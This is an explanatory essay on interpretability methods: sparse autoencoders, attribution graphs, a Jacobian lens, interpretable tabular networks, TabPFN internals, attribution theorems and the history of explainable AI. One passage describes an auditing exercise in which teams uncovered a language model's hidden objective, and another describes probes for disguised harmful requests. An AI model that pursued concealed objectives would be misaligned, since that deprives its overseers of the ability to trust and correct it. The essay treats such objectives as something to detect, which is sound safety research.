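Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A layer with many units has room for far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of units.

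Computing with learned features in superposition is harder than storing them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for a broad class of tasks, the number of units needed to compute m outputs in superposition grows at least as fast as √(m log m). To store m features, a number of units proportional to log m can be enough.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that superposition isn't the only possible cause of polysemantic units. A network could represent two features with two units but place each feature's direction halfway between the axes. Both units would then respond to both features, even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Elhage and colleagues' evidence also comes from tiny networks and synthetic data, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

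### Sparse autoencoders

If real networks do use superposition, one should look for the overlapping directions and leave the units alone. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning a large dictionary of directions and rewriting each list of activations a as a combination of a few of them. It computes

f = max(0, Wₑa + bₑ) and â = W_d f + b_d,

where f holds one strength for each dictionary entry, â is the reconstruction, and the columns of W_d are the directions in the dictionary. In the basic version, training minimises

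‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every nonzero entry, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each direction has length 1, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long.

In the example, a picture with a snout gives the activations (0.87, 0.5). An entry that points along the snout direction can reconstruct them with a strength of 1, which incurs a penalty of λ. Two entries that point along the individual units would need strengths of 0.87 and 0.5, which incur a penalty of 1.37λ. The penalty therefore favours the direction that corresponds to the learned feature, without any labels for snouts.

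The same arithmetic shows how the method can go wrong. If snouts and wheels often occur together (dogs in cars, for example), the activations will often be (0, 1). Describing these as a snout plus a wheel incurs a penalty of 2λ, but a single entry pointing straight up incurs only λ. The dictionary with the lowest total penalty may then include an entry for "snout with wheel", whether or not the network treats the pair as one thing.

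Two groups tried this on small language models in 2023. In May 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million entries for one layer in the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active for a given token. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. When they fixed that entry's strength at ten times its normal maximum, the model's replies described it as the bridge itself. Other entries responded to flattery, deception and errors in computer code. In June 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4.

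The output of a sparse autoencoder is in effect a table, with a row for each token, a column for each dictionary entry, and zeros in most of the cells. Researchers use it to try to recover what the pneumonia team started with, a list of named variables that people can read separately. But unlike the columns of a patient record, which are named before anyone fills them in, these columns have values and no names. A person, or more often another language model, looks at texts where an entry is active and writes a name that seems to fit, though it may fit only the texts where the entry is most active.

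### Missing entries and unstable dictionaries

Feature dictionaries contain many unused entries and are incomplete. In Templeton's largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries were never active. The team could find entries for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all.

An entry may also fail to activate in some cases that its name covers. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues found entries that appeared to mean "starts with S" but did not activate for particular words such as "short". A separate entry for "short" also represented its first letter, which avoided the training penalty for using two entries. This is called absorption. An asthma column would mislead a doctor in the same way if it left out everyone who was also recorded as having hay fever.

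The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and changed only those weights. With 131,000 entries per dictionary, only about 30% appeared in both dictionaries. If there were one true list of learned features and the method found it, the share should be much higher. Perhaps each run finds a different sample from a much longer list. That would be less damaging, but no single dictionary would then list everything the model represents.

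### Are the dictionaries useful?

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders. The team had tried to detect harmful requests from a language model's activations, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. Probes that used a few entries of a sparse autoencoder did worse, most clearly on the unfamiliar requests. The team decided to lower the priority of its work on sparse autoencoders. A month earlier, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion using more than a hundred classification datasets.

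These tests are fair, because people hoped the dictionaries would help with tasks like spotting harmful requests. But the researchers also knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it, and a probe needs both. The argument for the dictionaries is stronger when neither is available. In the same month, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an exercise in which four teams had to find a language model's hidden objective. Three succeeded, one of them mainly with a sparse autoencoder. The fourth team failed, but it could only prompt the model and had no access to its internals or training data. The successful teams had other tools as well, so the exercise can't show how much the dictionary helped.

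Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) made roughly this distinction, recommending sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts and other methods for acting on known ones. Their advice seems right on the present evidence, but it means that the concepts an autoencoder finds are only candidates, which researchers then have to check by other means.

### Attribution graphs

A dictionary lists what a layer represents but doesn't show how the model computes one entry from others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combined dictionaries with the older idea of circuits. It used transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a layer's output from its input, so they can stand in for the layer's computation. In the paper's version, each entry reads from one layer and can contribute to all later ones.

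Putting transcoders in place of the original units gives a replacement model, which is a surrogate in the same sense as TREPAN's tree. For a single prompt, the team then makes two adjustments. They add the transcoders' errors back in, so that the output matches the original exactly, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. After this, each entry's input is a plain sum,

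input to entry t = Σ (strength of entry s) × (weight from s to t),

over all earlier entries s, the words of the prompt and the error terms. If "Texas" has a strength of 2 and its weight to "say Austin" is 0.6, it contributes 1.2 points. Every entry in the model gets its own scorecard, and as with a rejected loan applicant, one can read off what contributed most. The attribution graph is the network of all these contributions, after a program has deleted the minor ones.

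*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, or it might first have worked out that the state is Texas. The graph contained both a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a path through a group of entries about Texas.

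To check the second path in the original model, the team suppressed the Texas entries and activated the ones for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than a heatmap or a probe can provide, because the prediction was specific and the test changed the original model. In another test, the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Entries for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line, and suppressing them there changed how the second line ended.

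The graphs remain hypotheses about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made small changes inside both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In one example, a version with separate transcoders for each layer showed entries for "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The version with transcoders that span layers, which gives shorter and more readable graphs, showed this as a single step. If the original model does have this reinforcement across layers, the shorter graph misrepresents how it works.

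Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for making such graphs of open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode, have since replicated and extended the method.

### Directions that come with names

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, starts instead from existing words, the tokens in the model's vocabulary, so researchers do not have to name the entries afterwards. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) dates the paper to 6 July 2026.

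For each layer, the method estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, now and at later positions in the text. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations in this layer).

Multiplying J by the model's output weights, which turn final activations into a score for every token, gives one direction per token. The direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "soccer" at some point. The team calls this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of derivatives. Unlike the directions a sparse autoencoder finds, each of these is labeled with a token from the start.

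In one test, the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens already showed "soccer" before the model answered. When the team replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, the model said it had been thinking of rugby. In another test, the team told the model to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. At one point in the copied sentence, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though the model wrote neither word.

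Removing the ten strongest of these directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced the model's score on two-step questions like the one about Dallas to nearly zero. The model could still classify a review as positive or negative and extract an answer from a passage, so it seems to need these directions for some kinds of inference but not others. Gurnee and colleagues compare the directions with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access in people, but the method's usefulness does not depend on that comparison.

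*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited. In one of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports that his team replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company. He finds the evidence for this kind of working memory convincing, but expects the lens to miss things and raise many false alarms. It could miss "twenty-two", for example, because many models write numbers digit by digit, so the number may have no token and therefore no direction. He also points out that the lens finds variables, not algorithms, so it can show that "nine" comes before "seven" but not how the model subtracts.

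### How much is left over

Three of these methods come with figures for how much of a model they capture:

| Method and model | Captured | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | at least 65% of the variation in activations | up to 35% |
| Transcoders with 30 million entries, Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 78% of the layers' outputs | 21.7%, and all attention patterns |
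| Jacobian lens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at most 10% of the variation in activations | at least 90% |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't form a ranking. They are also a poor guide to how much behaviour the methods explain. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens captures, which accounts for 6 to 7% of the variation, and the rest. When they swapped the captured part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

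Unfortunately, this applies to the leftovers too. Ameisen and colleagues also trained transcoders for a small model with 18 layers, where the error was only 11.5%. When the transcoders replaced the original units without any correction, the most likely next token stayed the same for just 50% of the test prompts. The team had left out prompts where the original model was very confident, so the figure for ordinary text would be higher. Similarly, when Gao's team at OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through their dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

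The part of a model's computation that an attribution graph doesn't capture appears in the graph as error terms, which Lindsey and colleagues say they can't interpret. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

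Barez and colleagues list inactive and duplicate entries, absorption, and instability between training runs among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. Researchers disagree about how to respond. Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious programme, in which researchers seek a complete account of a model, from a pragmatic one, in which they judge a method by whether it helps with a particular safety task. Google DeepMind's team had moved towards the pragmatic programme after its negative results.

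A complete account would also have to cover more than one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the weights between entries without using a particular prompt, but interference made most of the result hard to interpret. The result was mostly readable when they kept only the entries that matter for adding two numbers below 100, which left 2,931 entries in the 18-layer model.

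## Is the obstacle the data or the network?

The pneumonia GAM has named inputs and a formula that people can read, while an ImageNet network has neither, so comparing the two can't show whether the network is hard to interpret because of its inputs or because of its size and structure. Simple models of words or pixels, and deep networks trained on tables, help separate these causes.

### Simple models of words and pixels

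The newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", a word from the message headers, was a support vector machine, not a deep network. Ribeiro and colleagues had trained it on single words, but no word had a fixed weight, because the classifier compared each new message with training messages and gave the most similar ones the most influence. A random forest picked up the same cue. According to *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023), the forest had 500 trees and classified 92.4% of test messages correctly. By LIME's estimate, deleting "Posting" from one message would have lowered the probability the forest gave to atheism from 58% to 43%.

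A linear classifier can learn the same cue, but anyone who sorts its weights can find it. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, computes

score = constant + Σ (occurrences of word w) × log(rate of w in atheism messages / rate of w in Christianity messages).

Of the training messages that contained "Posting", 99% were about atheism. If the two groups posted the same number of messages, of similar length, the weight of "Posting" is about log 99 ≈ 4.6. One occurrence then raises the probability that a message is about atheism from 50% to 99%, and the word will be near the top of the sorted list.

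The reader of an explanation still has to recognise when a word is a bad basis for a prediction. Ribeiro's team found that without the headers, their classifier relied on the names of people who posted often. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applies LIME to a naive Bayes classifier that separates messages about cryptography from messages about electronics. For one message, LIME picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". The paper calls these words relevant and says they make the model seem credible. But David Sternlight was a frequent poster in the cryptography group and Netcom was an internet provider, so two of the three words probably identify a person instead of a topic.

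A reader can also look up every weight and still not understand the sum. Suppose a message contains "Posting" once, along with 200 other words that each count 0.03 in the other direction. Together those 200 words subtract 6 points and outweigh "Posting", yet none of them would appear in a list of the ten most important words. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute significantly to it. The readmission model had the same problem, even though its columns were clear.

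Lipton questions both halves of the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model isn't simulatable if it has too many inputs for a person to work through in reasonable time, and it isn't decomposable if its inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. Its training procedure is still well understood, but that does little to explain why a message got its score.

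Many image classifiers of the 2000s used such engineered inputs. A program computed histograms of oriented gradients, which record the strength of edges in each direction for every small cell of a photograph. A linear model then computed a weighted sum of thousands of these numbers. The sum was simple, but few people could say what any one weight meant.

A linear model of the raw pixels needs no feature engineering. Its formula is one line long, and a patient reader could check every step of the calculation for the example photograph. They would learn that "green, row 112, column 87" has a weight of 0.003, but not what that has to do with dogs. So inputs without individual meaning are enough to stop a reader from understanding a model, even when there is no network.

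### Why trees long did better than networks on tables

For about twenty years, people had little reason to use a deep network on a table, because boosted trees usually predicted better. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux used 45 datasets to investigate why. Networks tended to learn functions that were too smooth, whereas outcomes in tables often change abruptly at a threshold. Columns unrelated to the outcome also harmed ordinary networks more than trees.

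Their third explanation concerns the meaning of columns. Suppose somebody replaces age and blood pressure, both put on the same scale, with two mixtures:

0.8 × age + 0.6 × pressure and −0.6 × age + 0.8 × pressure.

The new columns contain the same information. An ordinary network does about as well with them as before, because its first layer forms mixtures anyway. A tree does worse, because it must approximate a single threshold on age with a staircase of thresholds on the mixtures. When the team mixed all the columns of their datasets this way, the networks overtook the trees.

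So trees had an advantage because somebody had chosen columns that matter individually, which also makes a table readable to people. Mixing the columns would also make a scorecard hard to interpret, since no clerk could say what 0.8 × age + 0.6 × pressure means. Pixels never offered this advantage because nobody chose them to matter individually.

### Networks with one curve per column

In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, including Caruana and Hinton, published a paper on neural additive models. Seet and colleagues describe these as GAMs in which a small neural network computes each curve. The network for age receives only the patient's age, so researchers can run it for every age from 18 to 100 and plot the result. The plot shows everything the network does, however many layers and weights it has, so depth alone doesn't make a model unreadable.

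The restriction is that the networks can't combine columns. For the invented patient whose risk is

4 + 6·old + 10·urea + 2·oxygen + 8·old·urea,

a sum of separate curves can't represent the last term. If all eight combinations are equally common, the best fit is 2 + 10·old + 14·urea + 2·oxygen, which gives her a risk of 28% instead of 30%. On a photograph the restriction would be crippling, because hardly anything can be recognised from pixels considered one at a time. The 150,528 curves would also be as meaningless as the weights of the linear model.

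Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, allow combinations by having a deep network write a new linear model for each row:

prediction = w₀(x) + w₁(x)·x₁ + … + wₘ(x)·xₘ.

The contribution of column j is wⱼ(x)·xⱼ. Training penalizes large weights, and the network handles all rows with one set of parameters, so similar rows tend to get similar linear models. On a toy dataset with two columns, the linear model that the network produced for one point correctly classified 84% of the point's 10 nearest neighbours and 77% of its 200 nearest. Kadra and colleagues report that the method is about as accurate as black-box models on tabular data.

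Each prediction is now a sum that anyone can check, but the network that produces the weights is unreadable. For the invented patient, the network could give urea a weight of 18 and age a weight of 6, or urea 10 and age 14. With the constant and the points for oxygen added, both pairs give exactly 30%. Urea and age interact, and the network has to split the effect of that interaction between them. The reader can see the split but can't tell why the network made it that way.

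### TabPFN

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*, presents a network without any such restriction. TabPFN is a transformer that receives a whole table of past cases with their outcomes, plus new cases, and predicts the outcomes of the new cases in one pass. The researchers trained it once, on about 100 million artificial tables. For each table, a program drew a random diagram of causes and effects, passed random numbers through it, and chose some of the resulting quantities as columns and one as the outcome. Each cell of a table has its own list of activations. In each layer, a cell exchanges information first with the other cells in its row and then with those in its column.

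On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours. With default settings, its average classification score was 0.939, against 0.752 for CatBoost, which uses boosted trees. The scores are scaled so that the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which can make small differences look large. Hospitals may gain less, since *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports no advantage for the foundation models.

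A logistic regression stores what it learns about pneumonia in its weights. TabPFN's weights are the same whether the table is about pneumonia, loans or mushrooms. Whatever it infers from the table exists only in its activations, so if doctors gave it the pneumonia records, there would be no asthma term for them to inspect or edit.

Doctors could still find the asthma pattern, because asthma is a column in the table. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024) adapts several methods for explaining finished models to the first version of the network. One of them computes a partial dependence plot in a single pass. Doctors could use it to set every patient's asthma entry to "yes", then to "no", and compare the average predicted risks.

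TabPFN also makes it easier to compute Shapley values, because nobody has to fill in the missing columns. Rundel and colleagues simply leave those columns out of the table and predict again, which amounts to training a new model without them. For one column, the same procedure gives a measure of importance:

importance of column j = error without column j − error with all columns.

Retraining a large network for each column is rarely practical, but TabPFN needs only one more pass per column. The same method works for rows, so researchers can also test which past patients improved the predictions.

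Leaving columns out avoids impossible patients, but the scores then show what the network can predict from each set of columns, not which columns it relies on when it has them all. In the earlier example where all the old patients and nobody else live in nursing homes, age and residence would get 5 points each, because TabPFN can predict the risk from either column alone. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains other models by using TabPFN to estimate what they would predict if only some columns were known.

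### Inside TabPFN

Researchers have also begun to study TabPFN's activations. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) tested the network on tables in which the outcome was a·b + c. A linear probe could recover the product a·b from the middle layers, although no column contained it. The signal faded in later layers. Another probe could recover the final answer at layer 5, two or three layers before the network's output stage could decode it.

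They had less success with coefficients. In tables where the outcome was αx + βy, they trained a probe to recover α and β from the activations of many separate runs, and it did badly. The probe worked when they merged all the tables into one and added a column that identified each pair of coefficients, but they suspect that it mostly recognised which table a row came from. TabPFN may represent the same quantity differently for each table. If so, a description of its activations on pneumonia data may not apply to loan data.

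A probe can't show whether a network uses the information it contains, so Gupta, Kumar and colleagues switched off attention heads in a later version of TabPFN (*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, 2026). This version has 18 layers, each with three heads that move information between columns. For the outcome a·b + c, switching off head 2 in the first layer changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as any other head. For a harder task with 50 columns, head 2 of a late layer had the largest effect (0.074), followed by head 2 of the first layer (0.066). The team tentatively suggests that the important layer shifts with the difficulty of the task, but two artificial tasks are weak evidence for that. The shared head number may also mean little, because heads in different layers share no weights.

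*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 49 datasets and found that, in one late layer of TabPFN's second version, each new case attends mostly to a few past cases. A doctor could use this, because the prediction is close to a vote among those cases, weighted by attention. If a new patient's attention is 0.5 on a patient who died and 0.3 and 0.2 on two who survived, the vote gives a 50% risk of death. On average, the vote classified 80.4% of cases correctly, compared with 85.4% for the full network. When the team spread the attention evenly over all past cases, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as always guessing the most common answer.

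TabICLv2, a rival network with about the same accuracy, behaves differently. Its answer is usually the class whose past cases have the average activation closest to the new case. Exchanging the two rules between the networks led to a loss of 33 to 40 percentage points. Biloš and colleagues caution that the rules describe how the networks behave and are not claims about their internal computation.

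With TabPFN, a doctor could get a short list of similar past patients and compare their 46 columns with the new patient's. ProtoPNet's prototypes allow a similar comparison, but people couldn't tell whether two birds' heads matched in colour or in shape. A patient record has each attribute in its own column, so the doctor can at least see where two patients agree, though not which of these agreements made the network treat them as similar.

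### A limit on attribution scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a limit on what some attributions can reveal about a model. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for some baseline cases.
- Linearity: the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores for its parts. If a model adds up separate curves, the score for age therefore comes from the age curve alone.

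The 2022 preprint states that for moderately rich classes of models, methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

One column is enough to see why. Here are two invented models that predict risk from age, with the five ages equally common among the baseline cases:

| Age | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
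| Model A | 6% | 12% | 20% | 26% | 6% | 14% |
| Model B | 6% | 26% | 20% | 12% | 6% | 14% |

For a patient of 60, the Shapley value of age is 20 − 14 = 6 points in both models. Integrated gradients with a baseline age of 40 give 20 − 6 = 14 points in both. But around the age of 60, the risk rises with age in model A and falls in model B. Someone who sees only the score can't tell the two models apart. If they answer "rises" 90% of the time, they are right about model A 90% of the time and about model B 10% of the time, which averages 50%, no better than guessing. Adding other columns with their own curves doesn't help, because linearity leaves the score for age unchanged.

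The example works because the score depends on the model's predictions for distant ages, which can change without affecting its predictions near 60. This isn't possible in a linear model, where the score for age is the slope multiplied by the distance from the average age. If the average is 60 and a patient of 70 gets 6 points, the risk must rise by 0.6 points a year. The theorem therefore holds only for classes of models rich enough to contain pairs like A and B.

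Neural networks easily meet this condition, but so do boosted trees and even GAMs, since A and B are both GAM curves. GAM users avoid the problem by looking at the curve instead of the score. The argument doesn't depend on pixels, depth or many inputs.

It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions mislead for any particular trained network. In the team's tests, tables proved easier than images. The team recommends choosing a precise question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. To learn whether risk rises at age 60, one can enter 59 and 61 and compare the predictions. A loan applicant who wonders whether four more months in her job would get her the loan can have the lender change that entry and run the model again. It is much harder to think of a useful question about a single pixel value, such as the green value in row 112, column 87. The difficulty therefore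 comes from the kind of model, but the remedy is easier to use on a table.

### Four combinations

| Inputs | Simple model | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Named columns | Pneumonia GAM: people can read the inputs and the calculation | TabPFN: people can read the inputs but not the calculation |
| Words or pixels | Linear classifier: people can follow the calculation, but it has too many terms or its inputs mean little | ImageNet network or language model: people can't follow the calculation, and single inputs explain little |

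Meaningless inputs and the arbitrary choice of a colour to stand for "missing" are problems with the data, and they are as troublesome in a linear model of pixels as in a network. TabPFN accepts a table with a column left out, but a photograph can't simply omit the green value at one point, so something has to be put in its place.

The network is the obstacle when people can't see how the inputs combine or can't correct a mistake directly. Doctors who found the asthma pattern in a GAM could correct it by redrawing one curve. With TabPFN, they would have to change the past cases or leave out the asthma column, and other columns such as wheezing might then produce the same effect.

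Some interpretability problems arise even without raw data or a network. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all assign importance to columns that have no association with the outcome, even in linear models. Suppose a disease depends on body weight, and the table contains the scale reading and the weight of the patient's clothes. The best model subtracts the weight of the clothes from the reading, so the clothes get a score although they have nothing to do with the disease. The score correctly describes the model, but a doctor would be wrong to take it as a fact about the disease.

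Naming a model's internal activations becomes hard to avoid only when the model is a deep network that takes raw data, such as pixels, as input. People can learn a good deal about TabPFN, a deep network for tabular data, without naming its activations, because they can change a patient's age and see how the prediction changes. A linear model of pixels has no internal units to name. But to explain an ImageNet network in terms of "fur" and "snout", researchers first have to find these concepts among its unlabelled activations, because its inputs are only pixels.

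The comparison is confounded because the models also differ in accuracy. TabPFN predicts about as well as the best models for tabular data, but no linear model of pixels comes close to a deep network's accuracy on photographs. So nobody can check whether a model of pixels that is both simple and accurate would be readable, and such a model may not exist.

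## Why did this research begin so late, and in separate groups?

The number of papers on explaining models began to climb about three years after the 2012 image network, and most were published after 2018. Earlier work was scattered and went by other names. When the subject grew, people from several fields took it up separately, and some didn't know about each other for years.

### Counting papers

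Molnar and colleagues looked up the terms "interpretable machine learning" and "explainable AI" in the research database Web of Science and in Google's search statistics. Both took off around 2015. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give newer figures from Web of Science:

| Search term | Earlier count | Papers in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "interpretable machine learning" | 4 (2014) | 960 |
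| "explainable artificial intelligence" | 22 (2018) | 1,963 |
| "mechanistic interpretability" | 3 (2022) | 23 |

The number of papers on "interpretable machine learning" doubled about every 15 months for ten years. Only 33 papers used that term or "interpretable artificial intelligence" in 2018, so nearly all the growth is recent.

A search like this misses papers that cover the same subject under another name. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had this problem with "mechanistic interpretability", because many researchers who study the insides of networks don't use the term. The databases also leave out blogs and forums, where much of the early work appeared. In the medical database PubMed, most of the results were about mechanisms in the body. Neither team compared its counts with the growth of machine learning as a whole, which would have caused part of the rise even if interest in explanation had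 stayed the same.

### Older work under other names

The problem is older than these terms. Alan Turing wrote in 1950, in a passage that Bau quotes, that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". By the 1990s, a small field was studying the problem. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) warned in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain them. NIPS, the leading conference on neural networks, published Towell and Shavlik's rule-extraction method in 1991, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues report a workshop there on the subject in 1996.

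Several recent methods closely resemble methods from that time. The causal index, from the 1990s, measures an input's influence on an output by multiplying the weights along each path between them and adding up the products. Suppose an input feeds two hidden units with weights of 2 and −1, and these feed the output with weights of 3 and 4. The index is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2. If the hidden units were linear, the index would equal the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which is what a saliency map displays.

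Barez and colleagues see a forerunner of today's circuits in work by Lee Giles and colleagues from 1992. Giles's team trained recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, to decide whether strings of zeros and ones followed a hidden rule. They then worked out the rule from the network:

1. Divide the range of each hidden unit's activation into a few intervals, which cuts the space of activations into boxes.
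2. Feed in strings and record which box the network is in after each symbol.
3. Treat each box as a state, and draw an arrow from one state to another for each symbol that moves the network between them.
4. Merge the states that behave identically.

The result is a finite automaton, a small diagram that a reader can trace by hand. For the rule "the string contains an odd number of ones", the automaton has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and each 1 switches it from one to the other.

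Sparse autoencoders also build on older work. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary of small patterns from photographs, such that each patch of a photograph could be rebuilt from only a few of them. The patterns were short edges at various angles, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Olshausen and Field wanted to understand the brain and worked with pixels, while later researchers applied the same idea to a network's activations.

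So the ideas appeared early, although researchers did little work on them until much later. The 89 papers reviewed by El Mekkaoui and colleagues span 35 years, or about two and a half a year. Their review is selective, but correcting for that could not plausibly bring the rate near the 960 papers published in 2024. They suggest that the field shrank after the 1990s because people lost interest in neural networks.

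### Was there anything to explain?

Perhaps there was little need to explain networks until they worked. The 2012 network, known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3% in the ImageNet competition, where an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's five best guesses. The runner-up, which classified photographs using hand-designed measurements, had an error rate of 26.2%. Bau calls this an "earthquake" for interpretable machine learning, because engineers realised how much accuracy they could gain by accepting layers of internal variables that nobody had designed to be understood.

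*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) adds that before 2012 each study usually built its own model and didn't share it. These models were generally more transparent, since people had designed the inputs. After 2012, researchers increasingly worked with the same few large networks. Explaining a unit in a shared network is more worthwhile, because many other researchers use that network and can check the result.

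If this account is right, attempts at explanation should follow soon after each kind of network becomes useful, and they do:

| Networks that became useful | Early attempts to explain them |
|---|---|
| Deep image networks, 2012 | Zeiler and Fergus's visualizations and the first saliency maps, 2013 |
| Recurrent language models, 2014–2015 | Units that track quotation marks and line length, 2015; tests of grammar, 2016 |
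| BERT, 2018 | Studies of its attention weights and of the syntax in its activations, 2019 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Anthropic's first report on circuits in small language models, 2021 |

Measured against the networks it studies, then, the research was hardly late at all. It took about a year.

Opaque models did exist before 2012, among them the neural networks for pneumonia, but AlexNet was the first that people didn't want to do without. The pneumonia team could use logistic regression instead and lose little accuracy. Replacing AlexNet with the runner-up would have meant about 70% more errors.

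Even useful opaque models don't always attract research into how they work. By the late 1990s banks were using Yann LeCun's networks to read the amounts on cheques, but this seems to have prompted little work on explaining the networks, perhaps because a clerk who doubted a reading could look at the cheque.

### Who was asking for explanations?

The usual explanation for the timing is pressure from regulators. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. *A Legal Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision Making?* (Edwards, 2020) quotes Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". The right has exceptions and covers only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".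 The regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, a part of the preamble that guides courts but doesn't create rights by itself.

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation", and many people repeated the claim. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR contains only a limited "right to be informed". On their reading, a lender could comply by describing in general how its system works, without telling a rejected applicant what counted against her. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed. According to DataEthics' *GDPR Does Entail a Right to Explanation*, they concluded that no single provision is called a right to explanation, but that the right isn't "illusory". They argued that information is "meaningful" only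 if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right would achieve much even if it existed, since few people have the time or knowledge to act on an explanation.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice took a position closer to that of Selbst and Powles. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone wouldn't be enough. It suggested that the agency could tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is what the invented loan applicant who was new to her job wanted to know.

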